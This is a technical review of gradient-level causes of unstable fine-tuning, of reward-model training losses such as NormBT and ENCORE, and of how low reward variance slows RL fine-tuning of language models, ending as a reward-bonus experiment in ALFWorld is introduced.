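Mosbach and colleagues recommend Adam with bias correction, a peak step size of 2 × 10⁻⁵, and 20 passes through a small dataset instead of three. In *Improving Stability of Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models via Component-Wise Gradient Norm Clipping*, Yang and Ma (2022) compared this recipe with bias correction alone and with their own method, which clips the gradient of each weight matrix separately. The table gives the average score and standard deviation over 25 seeds. MRPC tests whether a model can recognise paraphrases.

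| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 50.9 ± 4.5 | 84.0 ± 3.9 | 45.6 ± 25.6 |
| Bias correction alone | 70.6 ± 4.0 | 89.2 ± 2.1 | 59.2 ± 11.1 |
| Mosbach and colleagues' recipe | 67.3 ± 2.7 | 90.3 ± 0.8 | 62.1 ± 1.8 |
| Clipping each matrix separately | 73.1 ± 1.3 | 90.5 ± 0.6 | 62.2 ± 1.7 |

The correction alone brought most of the improvement in average scores, and longer training made the results more consistent. A single failed run could account for the high standard deviation of 11.1 on CoLA, since one score of 0 and 24 scores of 62 have a standard deviation of about 12. Zhang and colleagues had a standard deviation of only 1.5 on CoLA with the correction and three passes, but they kept the best checkpoint of each run, which can hide a late failure.

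The scores in the first and third rows come from Mosbach and colleagues' paper and the others from Yang and Ma's own runs, so small differences between the two sources mean little. Adam largely cancels any constant rescaling of the gradient, so Yang and Ma's clipping probably works by limiting sudden jumps in one matrix's gradient, which v is slow to adjust to. Clipping worked about equally well with thresholds from 0.01 to 1, but at 5 the standard deviation on CoLA rose to 15.4.

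Results can vary between runs even when none of them fails. Mosbach and colleagues found that models with the same training loss could differ noticeably in accuracy on new examples. They attribute this to differences in generalisation, and changing the gradients may not remove it.

### Are vanishing gradients the cause?

Oversized early updates may cause the failures, with the gradients vanishing afterward. This fits the evidence from Mosbach and colleagues better than their own explanation, which is that vanishing gradients cause the failures.

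All runs start from the same pretrained weights, so the seed barely affects the backbone's Jacobians at the first step. If those Jacobians were enough to cause failure, every run would fail. The successful run also had small gradients for its first 70 updates, but it recovered. Bias correction, the remedy with the largest effect, only makes the early updates smaller.

The damage seems to be in the top layers, which changed dramatically in failed runs while most of the other layers barely changed. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, Bui and Wang (2026) found that the final hidden states of a collapsed RoBERTa-large classifier were nearly identical for ten different inputs. A classification head on top of such vectors can learn only how common each class is. The lower layers could still fix the problem, but they receive almost no gradient.

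On this account, vanishing gradients prevent a failed run from recovering but do not start the failure. Mosbach and colleagues' loss plots support this, since the failed model sat in a region of small gradients, separated from the successful model by a barrier. A stronger test would be to restore the top layers of a failed model to their pretrained weights and resume training with smaller steps. If training then succeeded, it would show that the lower layers had been usable all along.

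Adam's rescaling normally compensates for small gradients like those in the lower layers, but a large value of its constant ε weakens this effect. Mosbach and colleagues set ε to 10⁻⁶, 100 times the usual value, so a layer with gradients of about 10⁻⁷ per weight learns at only 9% of its normal speed.

It is also unclear whether the gradients of individual examples vanish at all. A mini-batch's gradient can be small because the top layers shrink every example's gradient or because the examples' gradients cancel. Bui and Wang argue that they cancel. In a failed run, the gradients of correctly and wrongly classified examples pointed in opposing directions in 90% of updates, and they conflicted much less in a successful run.

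This evidence does not show that cancellation came before the collapse. If a model gives every input the same prediction, the correctly classified examples all belong to one class and the wrongly classified ones to the other. The gradients from the two classes push the logit in opposite directions, and this happens in any collapsed model, whatever caused the collapse.

Bui and Wang ran a more informative experiment, scaling down the gradients of correctly classified examples so that they wouldn't cancel those of misclassified ones. Across six tasks, RoBERTa-large's average accuracy rose from 78.7% to 85.8%, and the average standard deviation between seeds fell from 11.1 points to 1.4. The focal loss, which works similarly, reduced the standard deviation to 4.5 points. Cancellation therefore probably helps to keep runs stuck. Measuring each example's gradient norm separately in a failed run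 would show how much of the vanishing is due to cancellation.

### Replacing the top layers

If the top layers are the weak point, discarding their pretrained weights may help. Zhang and colleagues randomly reinitialized the top one to six blocks of BERT, along with the small layer between the backbone and the head. They chose the number of blocks using validation data and used bias correction throughout.

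Replacing the pretrained top layers' weights with new ones improved the average score on every dataset tested when training lasted three passes through the data. The largest gain was on a three-class task cut down to 1,000 examples, where accuracy rose from 52.2% to 66.4% and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 points to 0.6. With longer training, accuracy on this task reached 67.5% without new weights and 68.8% with them, so the pretrained top layers mainly slowed learning. Replacing too many layers removed useful features, and the gains levelled off or reversed.

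Deliberately erasing part of the pretrained network made training more reliable, which is further evidence against forgetting as the cause of the instability. Yang and Ma instead protected the pretrained weights by training the top layer first and then unfreezing the layers below one by one. The weights changed less than in ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy was significantly lower. Yang and Ma suggest that the top layers had already settled and could not adapt when the lower ones began to change. They also say that Mosbach and colleagues blamed forgetting for the instability, but that study concluded the opposite.

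### Low-rank adapters

Many developers now fine-tune large models with low-rank adapters. They freeze a pretrained weight matrix W and replace it in the calculation with

W + sBA,

where s is a constant and only B and A are trained. If W has 1,024 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, then B is 1,024 × 8 and A is 8 × 1,024, so training adjusts about 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A usually starts with random values and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, and the model initially behaves exactly like the pretrained one.

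Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the whole matrix W + sBA. By the chain rule, the gradient is sGAᵀ for B and sBᵀG for A. At the first step B is zero, so A's gradient is exactly zero. B still receives a nonzero gradient, and once B has changed, A receives one too.

A scalar example shows how quickly this happens. Let the loss be ½(ba − 1)², with a = 0.5, b = 0 and η = 0.1. At the first step, the derivative is −0.5 for b and 0 for a. Gradient descent moves b to 0.05, so at the second step the derivative for a is −0.049. That is about a tenth of b's derivative, but Adam would largely compensate for this difference. With bias correction, its first nonzero update to a would be about 0.74η.

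If the head also starts at zero, as in HaloGuard, A's first gradient arrives one step later. Only the head receives a gradient at the first step, B follows at the second and A at the third. A log of the first two steps would therefore show zero gradients for A in every layer, even in a healthy run.

Setting both A and B to zero, by contrast, would stall the adapter permanently. Each matrix's gradient is a product that includes the other matrix, so both gradients would stay at zero, and Adam cannot rescale a gradient of exactly zero. A developer can tell the two cases apart by checking the gradients again after a few updates.

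### Does the problem persist?

Standard versions of Adam now include the bias correction, but some runs still fail with models of BERT's generation. In *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent*, RoBERTa-large failed on several tasks with some of the ten seeds. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned the same model with five seeds per task. With a peak step size of 2 × 10⁻⁵, RTE accuracy averaged 69.6% with a standard deviation of 18.2 points, which is about what two failed runs and three runs near 83% would give. A second set of RTE runs with half that step size averaged 84.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The two sets also split the data differently, so the smaller step size may not be the only reason for the improvement.

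Zhou and colleagues also compared individual predictions. On MRPC, accuracy varied by less than a percentage point between seeds, but two runs disagreed on average on about 8% of the examples. Two safety classifiers with the same accuracy could block different prompts.

Results for newer encoders (models that, like BERT, read a whole text at once) are mixed. *ModernBERT or DeBERTaV3?* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2025) compared French versions of three encoder designs. Only the versions of ModernBERT, the newest design, sometimes failed to converge, and this happened on question answering. On the classification tasks, the standard deviation over five seeds was below 0.7 points for every model, but only the best settings found for each model were measured this way. *TabiBERT* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.13 points over five seeds for a Turkish model of the ModernBERT type on a task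 similar to RTE. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports 0.75 points for a detector of AI-written text.

The way researchers report results can also hide failures. *Avey-B* (2026), which introduces another encoder, reports the best score of five seeds when it compares design choices. If 48% of runs failed, as in Zhang, Wu and colleagues' RTE experiment without bias correction, the best of five would still look normal 97% of the time.

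There is less evidence on decoders, the text-generating models that most recent safety classifiers are based on. These models can collapse, as HaloGuard did before its developers set the head to zero.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times with low-rank adapters, changing only the seed. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the runs, though with only three runs the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The largest effect the paper measured was 6.3 points, and it estimates that testing even that effect properly would take about 11 seeds per setting. The task was to write out reasoning and an answer rather than to classify.

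Published results for safety classifiers vary little between training runs, but each study compared only three or four seeds or data subsets. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) trained its guard model with three seeds and reports standard deviations of 0.10 to 1.08 points in F1 for classifying prompts. That model writes short arguments for and against before it gives a verdict, so training it is closer to training for ordinary text generation than to training a new head. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) also used three seeds and describes its variation as generally low. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trained guard models on four random subsets of its data, and the standard deviation fell from 1.6 points with 500 examples to 0.5 with 5,000.

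These three papers report no failed runs, but they include too few runs to rule out a substantial failure rate. If a recipe failed 30% of the time, three runs with different seeds would still all succeed about a third of the time. At a failure rate of 10%, a developer would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

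## Which preference pairs teach a reward model

Even when fine-tuning doesn't collapse, a reward model can learn far more from some preference pairs than from others. The gradient from each pair depends on how badly the model ranks it and on how far apart the backbone's hidden states for the two responses are. A pair whose responses differ only in one decisive detail can therefore contribute very little.

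### The gradient for one pair

The derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the reward difference d is σ(d) − 1. For one pair, the chain rule therefore gives

gradient of the loss = (σ(d) − 1) × (gradient of the preferred score − gradient of the rejected score).

The size of the first factor, the prediction error, falls from 0.993 at d = −5 to 0.007 at d = 5, so a pair has less effect on training as the model learns to rank it correctly. The second factor is the difference between the two score gradients, so anything they have in common cancels.

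A fading gradient is useful if the model has learned why the preferred response is better, because the remaining gradient then comes from pairs it still ranks wrongly. It is harmful if the model relies on a shortcut, such as scoring the preferred response higher only because it is longer. At a reward difference of d = 5, less than 1% of the maximum gradient is then left to teach the real reason, as in gradient starvation.

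A model in *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025) may have learned such a shortcut. Li, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on safety preferences and tested it on pairs that each contained a refusal and an answer. It ranked 84% to 99% of the pairs correctly, depending on the test, when the refusal was better, but only 13.6% when the prompt was harmless and the answer was better. A model that simply scored refusals higher would produce this pattern, but a lack of harmless prompts in the training data could have caused the pattern without any gradient fading.

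Mislabelled pairs keep producing large gradients as the model learns to rank the responses correctly. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that the model scores the truly better response 5 points higher in every pair. The error factor is 0.007 for the correctly labelled pairs and 0.993 for the mislabelled ones, so the wrong labels supply 89% of the total. If the pairs are otherwise alike, the wrong labels pull the score difference d back to ln 19 ≈ 2.9, where σ(d) = 0.95, which is the right level of confidence for data with 5% errors. The danger is that a model with enough capacity and training time memorises the wrong labels one by one.

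Random label noise alone need not prevent a reward model from learning. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, drew labels at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them. The reward models still selected better responses as the number of comparisons grew, with quality judged by a much larger model. Most such reversals affect nearly tied pairs, so the result is weak evidence about annotators who share a bias.

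### Representation distance

Let w be the head's weights, and let u be the final hidden state of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The gradient for w is (σ(d) − 1)u, so its length is the size of the prediction error, 1 − σ(d), times the length of u. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) call the length of u the representation distance in *When Distance Distracts*.

Compare two pairs:

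- The model ranks the first pair wrongly, with d = −1, and the distance is 0.1. The head's gradient has length 0.731 × 0.1 = 0.073.
- The model ranks the second pair correctly, with d = 1, and the distance is 10. The head's gradient has length 0.269 × 10 = 2.69.

The misranked pair moves the head about 37 times less than the correctly ranked one. It changes its own reward difference d about 3,700 times less, because a step along u changes d in proportion to the squared distance.

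Such a confident mistake on a close pair is unusual, because the size of d cannot exceed the length of w times the distance between the hidden states. The first pair is possible only if w has a length of at least 10. If w has length 1, a pair at distance 0.1 has a d between −0.1 and 0.1, and its error factor stays close to 0.5. Close pairs are therefore mostly near-ties. Their error factors do not vanish, but they contribute little to the head's gradient until the backbone moves their hidden states apart.

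Adam does not correct this imbalance, because it leaves each pair's share of the batch gradient unchanged. Raising the learning rate does not easily solve the problem either, because the curvature bound for the head grows with the squared distance, so distant pairs limit the step size.

### Does the backbone follow the same rule?

The head holds only a tiny share of the weights. For the backbone, the gradient is

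(σ(d) − 1)(J₁ − J₂)ᵀw,

where J₁ and J₂ contain the derivatives of the preferred and rejected hidden states with respect to the backbone's weights. Xie and colleagues assume that the size of J₁ − J₂ is at most a constant times the representation distance (a Lipschitz condition). If so, close pairs also produce small gradients in the backbone.

Even in a smooth network, a preference pair can give the backbone a gradient when it gives the head none. For example, the backbone h = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂, with both weights equal to 1, maps the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) to h = 1. If two responses have these inputs, the distance between their representations is zero and the head gets no gradient. But the derivatives of h with respect to the backbone's weights are (1, 0) for the first response and (0, 1) for the second. With a head weight of 1, the backbone's gradient therefore has length 0.71, and one update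 separates the two responses.

The assumption also gives only an upper limit on the gradient's size, so a large distance does not guarantee a large gradient. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the distance and the norm of the reward difference's full gradient in gemma-2b-it, a chat model with about two billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the correlation was 0.68 at the start and 0.93 after some training. Part of the correlation is automatic, because the full gradient includes the head's gradient, whose norm equals the distance. Distance is still a useful guide, though less reliable early in training.

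Among pairs with nearly the same d, gradient norms also rose with distance. Xie and colleagues measured pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners in four categories: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the smallest distances and the smallest average gradients, while Chat and Safety pairs were much farther apart. A refusal shares few words with a harmful answer, but a correct program can be almost identical to a faulty one. In one pair, the only difference is that the faulty program tests whether `n` is prime instead of `j`.

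### NormBT and its alternatives

To correct the imbalance, Xie and colleagues propose NormBT, which multiplies each pair's loss by

average distance/(the pair's distance + ε),

where ε is a small constant and the average is a running one over recent batches. Backpropagation treats this weight as a constant. If the average distance is 5, the two pairs above get weights of about 50 and 0.5, and the misranked pair moves the head 2.7 times as far as the correctly ranked one. NormBT removes only one of the two factors of distance, however. The misranked pair's own reward difference still changes 37 times less.

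Xie and colleagues compared NormBT with several existing methods:

- A margin inside the loss replaces d with d − m, where m is the difference between the annotators' ratings. With m = 2 and d = 2, the error factor is 0.5 instead of 0.12, so the pair fades later.
- A margin outside the loss multiplies the loss by m, so that clear preferences count more.
- Label smoothing treats each label as having a 10% chance of being wrong, which changes the first factor to σ(d) − 0.9.
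- Score centring penalises scores that drift away from an average of zero.

Label smoothing reverses the sign of the gradient above d = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, so Xie and colleagues' description of it as a uniform weakening of the gradient holds only below that point. At d = 5, label smoothing pushes the two scores together about 14 times as strongly as the plain loss pushes them apart.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on RewardBench for gemma-2b-it trained on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of open preference datasets.

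| Training method | Reasoning | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry loss | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| Margin inside the loss | 73.0 | 71.2 |
| Margin outside the loss | 78.1 | 72.5 |
| Label smoothing | 72.3 | 70.0 |
| Score centring | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| Layer normalisation before the head | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| Gradient clipping | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| NormBT | 80.7 | 73.6 |

NormBT also improved accuracy on reasoning with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and with a second dataset, Skywork. Across the four combinations of model and dataset, reasoning accuracy rose by 3.3 to 7.6 points. The average over all categories rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points (recalculated from the category scores, because one average in the paper does not match them). Some scores fell slightly, such as Llama's Chat and Safety scores after training on Skywork.

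Xie and colleagues repeated the comparison between NormBT and the plain loss with five seeds on 40,000 pairs. NormBT's gain on reasoning was 5.2 points, with a stated uncertainty of 2.1, so the improvement is probably real. Differences of one or two points between single runs in the table may be noise. Clipping achieved about half of NormBT's gain on reasoning without weighting individual pairs, perhaps because it shrinks updates dominated by distant pairs. All the runs used gradient descent with momentum, so we don't know how large the gain would be with Adam, which is more commonly used.

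Reweighting did not help with Chat-Hard. Every model in the table scored between 37% and 42% on it, which is worse than guessing, and NormBT scored slightly lower than the plain loss. Training the same backbone on Skywork with the plain loss raised the score from 40% to 73%, so for these pairs the training data mattered far more than the size of each pair's gradient.

### Are close pairs always worth learning?

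A small distance between two responses can mean that the backbone has missed a decisive difference, or that no real difference exists. Two paraphrases of the same answer are close, for example, and an annotator may choose between them at random. The plain loss rightly gives such a pair little influence. With an average distance of 5, NormBT gives a pair at distance 0.1 about 50 times the weight it has under the plain loss, whether the label reflects a serious bug or a random choice.

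Xie and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They removed pairs with identical ratings and argue that most close pairs in their curated data are difficult but meaningful. Their gains on reasoning support this argument for their datasets. Pairs sampled automatically from one model may include many more near-duplicates.

The two-weight backbone above shows another risk. If two hidden states nearly coincide but their derivatives differ, the pair gets a very large weight even though the backbone's gradient is already of normal size. Capping the weight would reduce both risks, and annotating the closest pairs again would show how many of their labels are reliable.

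### Safety rules that receive almost no gradient

The same cancellation that weakens close pairs can keep one part of a reward model from learning. In Li and colleagues' multi-head reward model, each of ten heads scores a response on one safety rule, such as respect for privacy or avoidance of toxic language. The overall reward is a weighted sum of these scores. Their method, ENCORE, gives less weight to rules whose ratings have high entropy, meaning the ratings are spread evenly over the possible values.

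They justify this by considering what would happen if the Bradley–Terry loss trained the weights. Let e be a rule's score for the preferred response minus its score for the rejected one, and let d be the same difference in total reward. The gradient for the rule's weight is the average of (σ(d) − 1)e over the preference pairs. If e is unrelated to which response people prefer, its positive and negative values cancel, so a weight that starts near zero stays there.

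The proof needs the small starting value because a useless rule with a larger weight c affects d. When its e is positive, d rises and the prediction error shrinks, so positive and negative values of e no longer cancel in the gradient. The remaining gradient is roughly c times the average of σ(d)(1 − σ(d))e², which pushes the weight toward zero. Since the loss is convex in these weights, the weight of a useless rule ends near zero from any starting point if training lasts long enough.

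That can take a very long time. Suppose all ten weights start at 0.1 and e has a standard deviation of 0.2. The gradient is then at most about 0.01c. With plain gradient descent, halving the weight takes at least 700 steps at η = 0.1 and about 3.5 million at η = 2 × 10⁻⁵. In a short run from equal weights, useless rules would therefore keep almost all their influence.

The proof also treats high entropy as random guessing, which is a more serious weakness. Entropy measures how widely the ratings spread, not which response gets the higher one. A rule could use every rating equally often and still always rate the better response higher. The link between entropy and accuracy is therefore empirical. Across the ten rules, Li and colleagues found correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on two safety datasets, with ratings from a Llama model.

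ENCORE sets each rule's weight in proportion to exp(−entropy/2) instead of training it. The penalty is mild: with eleven possible ratings, a rule with maximum entropy keeps 30% of the weight of a rule that always gives the same rating. The theorem's near-zero weights therefore do not describe ENCORE. On RewardBench's safety pairs, ENCORE reached 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for weights set by a trained network. Li and colleagues also report a test with a second backbone, but its five task scores are identical to another experiment's, although the averages differ. This is probably a copying error, so the test adds little support.

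### Starting the head at zero

A reward head that starts at zero, like HaloGuard's, passes no gradient to the backbone until the second step, because w is a factor in the backbone's gradient. All scores are equal at first, so d = 0 for every pair and the head's gradient is −0.5 times the average u. The first update therefore moves the head in the direction of the average difference between preferred and rejected responses, and distant pairs contribute most to that average.

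The backbone's first gradients are very small when the head's weights start at zero. With Adam and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one update gives a head with 1,024 weights a length of about 0.0003, whereas random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 would have a length of about 0.64. The backbone's gradient at the second step is therefore roughly 2,000 times smaller than with a random head, although Adam's rescaling makes up for most of the difference.

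Aouad and colleagues used random weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same value that made HaloGuard collapse. Cancellation may explain why it worked for them. A classifier's logit depends on the whole hidden state, whereas the reward difference depends only on u. If u has length 20, the initial reward differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, compared with 2.7 for HaloGuard's logits. They also clipped the gradient norm to 1, which limits the effect of bad initial weights.

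### Which training choices have developers tested?

The recipes from 2025 and 2026 share some settings that their authors did not test. The table covers the recipes of Xie and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), whose paper *RLBFF* describes a 70-billion-parameter reward model they trained at NVIDIA.

| Choice | Setting | Basis |
|---|---|---|
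| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁵ where stated | tested in three of the four |
| Passes through the data | one in all four | convention, citing earlier work on overfitting |
| Head's initial weights | random in Aouad and colleagues | convention |
| Precision | BF16 with a 32-bit copy of the weights in Aouad and colleagues | convention, supported by arithmetic |
| Margin | optional | tested, with mixed results |
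| Label smoothing | optional | tested, with lower average accuracy |
| Score centring | optional | tested, with no change in average accuracy |

The evidence is best for the learning rate, though still limited. Aouad and colleagues found that training worked with learning rates from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. They then compared 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁵ on 75,000 comparisons and chose 10⁻⁵ because it gave a lower loss on held-out pairs. Wang and colleagues tried 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for their Bradley–Terry model. The smallest value worked best, so an even smaller one might have worked better.

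The 32-bit copy of the weights matters because BF16 rounding would erase most updates at these learning rates. The results for score centring do not cover its other possible benefit, keeping scores in a range where BF16 can represent small differences. Ranking accuracy also does not measure how well the scores train a policy.

When a reward model trains for a single pass, more data also means more updates. Aouad and colleagues used 600 comparisons per update, so their largest dataset of 300,000 comparisons gave 500 updates and their smallest gave one. Some of the improvement they attribute to more data may come from more updates, as Mosbach and colleagues found for BERT. A run that repeated a small dataset until it reached 500 updates would separate the two effects.

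Another convention is to apply the loss only to the score at the last token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) tested this choice on seven backbones with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. With the standard loss, the models ranked 84% to 94% of held-out pairs correctly at the end of the responses, but only 48% to 60% halfway through. Nikulkov then added two loss terms that pull each token's score toward the final score and toward the next token's score. Accuracy halfway through rose to between 58% and 89%, while accuracy at the end changed by at most 0.6 points.

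The extra training signal made the earlier scores meaningful but did not improve the final ranking. Given only the first half of each response, the largest model could pick the winner in 89% of pairs. So in this dataset the winner is often recognisable before a late mistake could appear, perhaps from an early refusal or from writing style. Such pairs do little to teach a reward model to check an answer to its end.

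## Accurate reward models that stall the policy

Suppose that a policy answers a prompt in one of two ways, each half of the time, and that the reward model scores the better response 0.501 and the other 0.500. The ranking is correct, but the policy learns almost nothing from it. Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward, 0.501p + 0.500(1 − p), where p is the probability of the better response. If p is the sigmoid of a single logit, the derivative with respect to that logit is

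p(1 − p) × (0.501 − 0.500) = 0.00025.

With scores of 1 and 0, the derivative would be 0.25. At η = 0.1, raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 would take about 133 steps, compared with about 133,000 steps for scores of 0.501 and 0.500. Both reward models are 100% accurate.

They differ in reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among the responses the current policy is likely to give to one prompt. Reward variance is the average squared distance between a response's score and the average score for that prompt. It is 0.25 for the scores 1 and 0, and 0.00000025 for the close scores. Its square root is the reward standard deviation.

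### Why low variance means a small gradient

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a small reward standard deviation forces the policy gradient for a prompt to be small. The reasoning runs as follows:

- The policy gradient is an average over the policy's responses. Each response contributes its score minus the average score, times the gradient of its log-probability. Anything that all the scores have in common cancels.
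- If the likely responses all score about the same, the score difference is close to zero for almost everything in the average.
- A rare response may score far above the others, but it counts only in proportion to its probability.
- No response can make up for a tiny score difference with an enormous gradient. Because the model chooses each token with a softmax, the gradient of a response's log-probability has a length of at most √2 · Lγ. Here L is the number of tokens, and γ is the most by which the Jacobian of the token logits with respect to the weights can stretch a vector.

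For scores between −1 and 1, their theorem limits the gradient norm to

6Lγ × (reward standard deviation)^(2/3).

Making the standard deviation 1,000 times smaller lowers this limit 100-fold. The steps above give a tighter limit, √2 · Lγ times the standard deviation itself, so the argument does not depend on the exponent. The limit holds for any average reward, so the gradient can vanish while the policy is still bad.

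Supervised fine-tuning uses the same softmax but avoids the problem because it minimises −ln π, where π is the probability of a target response. The derivative of the logarithm contains 1/π, which cancels the factor π from the softmax, just as cross-entropy cancels the slope of the sigmoid. Suppose a response with its own logit has a probability of one in a million. If it alone earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to its logit is about 0.000001, whereas the derivative of the fine-tuning loss with that response as the target has a size of about 1.

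### A benchmark and a repair

Razin and colleagues looked for this effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They trained two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In three of the datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and a reward standard deviation near zero. The pretrained model often continued the text instead of doing the task, so its likely responses were all about equally bad.

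Reinforcement learning changed the average reward least on prompts whose rewards initially had a small standard deviation. In NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward standard deviation and the later change in its average reward was 0.48, compared with 0.05 for supervised fine-tuning.

Poor sampling could also cause these correlations, because a policy that never samples a good response cannot estimate the gradient well and so learns slowly. To remove this factor, the team built three classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could calculate the gradient exactly. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time on the inputs with a low standard deviation, while supervised training did so quickly. Poor sampling therefore cannot fully explain the correlations.

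A short phase of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning was the most effective fix. On NarrativeQA, it raised the final training reward from 0.10 to 0.54. Larger step sizes, more random sampling and a bonus for randomness all left the reward below 0.10. Supervised fine-tuning on 1% of the labelled prompts, with 40% of the usual steps, reached 96% of the reward from the full phase.

Supervised fine-tuning raises the reward by itself, so a higher final reward does not show that fine-tuning helped the later reinforcement learning. But the gain made during reinforcement learning was also 5 to 18 times as large with it. The models were small and none of the rewards came from human feedback, so these figures may not apply to large reward-model pipelines.

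### From a small gradient to slow training

A small gradient at the start does not prove that training will be slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, showed that it cannot. Low variance also makes the higher derivatives of the objective small, which keeps the gradient from growing fast. The minimum training time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is proportional to

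(average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average covers the training prompts under the initial policy. The limit applies to the true reward as well as to the reward model's scores.

This result gives the direction of the effect, but only experiments can show whether it is large enough to matter in practice. For responses of 512 tokens, a variance of 0.111, γ = 1 and a target gain of 0.1, the guaranteed minimum is about a tenth of one plain gradient step at η = 10⁻⁷.

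In the main experiment, the policy was Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the "true" reward in place of human judgement. The team trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

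They then rescaled each model's scores to a total variance of 1 across prompts and responses, so the reward variance in the table is roughly the share of the total that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which do not help the policy choose a response. The Bradley–Terry loss does not limit those differences because it never compares responses to different prompts.

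| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, scores compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

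The compressed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first pass through the training prompts, one of the imperfect models worked better than ArmoRM itself.

After half a pass through the training prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The gain correlated most strongly with the average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94.

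The published rank correlations imply that these figures come from only six reward models. The rank correlation between variance and true reward was 0.71, and random orderings of six items produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 14% of the time. Among the five trained models, variance also rose with accuracy on the policy's own responses, so the effects of the two cannot be separated using those models alone. The compressed model makes it possible to separate them, but its low variance was introduced deliberately. The experiment therefore shows that perfect accuracy is not enough, but not how often trained reward models have this problem. Razin and colleagues report similar findings with a smaller policy, different supervised data and a different source of true rewards.

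Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a reward model gives a high score to one excellent response and the same low score to everything else. A policy that produces this response a tenth of the time gets a useful gradient, while one that produces it once in a million times gets almost none. In an experiment with four public reward models, which one led to the highest true reward depended on the policy, so a single ranking of reward models for all policies can mislead.

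### Larger scores, normalised scores and Adam

Multiplying every score by 1,000 would raise the derivative in the opening example to 0.25. With exact gradients, this simple fix works for that prompt, but it has several weaknesses in real training:

- The constant enlarges the gradient of every prompt equally. In the compressed model, the affected prompts would still have score differences 1,000 times smaller than under ArmoRM, while the others would not.
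- Developers estimate the gradient from a few sampled responses, and the constant multiplies the error in that estimate too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that scaling the rewards did not change the trends, though they think it might help with more samples per prompt.
- The difference may already be gone. The number format BF16 rounds both 0.500 and 0.501 to 0.5.

The penalty for drifting from the initial policy also limits how much small score differences can change the policy. Most developers subtract from the score λ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Under the best possible policy, each response's probability is then its initial probability times a factor proportional to exp(score/λ). At λ = 0.05, the value in the Pythia experiment, a score difference of 0.001 raises p from 0.5 to only 0.505, however long training lasts. Multiplying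 the scores by 1,000 would remove this limit, but it would have the same effect on the best policy as dividing λ by 1,000, which nearly removes the protection against drift.

GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, offers a better answer because it rescales each prompt separately. It samples a group of responses to one prompt and replaces each score r with

(r − m)/(s + ε),

where m and s are the group's mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant. The scores 0.500 and 0.501 become −1 and 1, exactly as 0 and 1 would. The division enlarges arbitrary differences as much as meaningful ones, however. Two equally good paraphrases with slightly different scores get the same weight as a correct and an incorrect answer. If all the sampled responses score the same, the normalised scores are all zero and the prompt still teaches nothing.

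*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much harm this amplification can do. Wang trained language-model agents on household tasks in the text game ALFWorld. An agent received a reward of 10 for completing a task and 0 for failing. It also received a bonus whenever its prediction of the next observation became more accurate, and lost the same amount when accuracy fell. The bonuses could total at most 0.1 per attempt.

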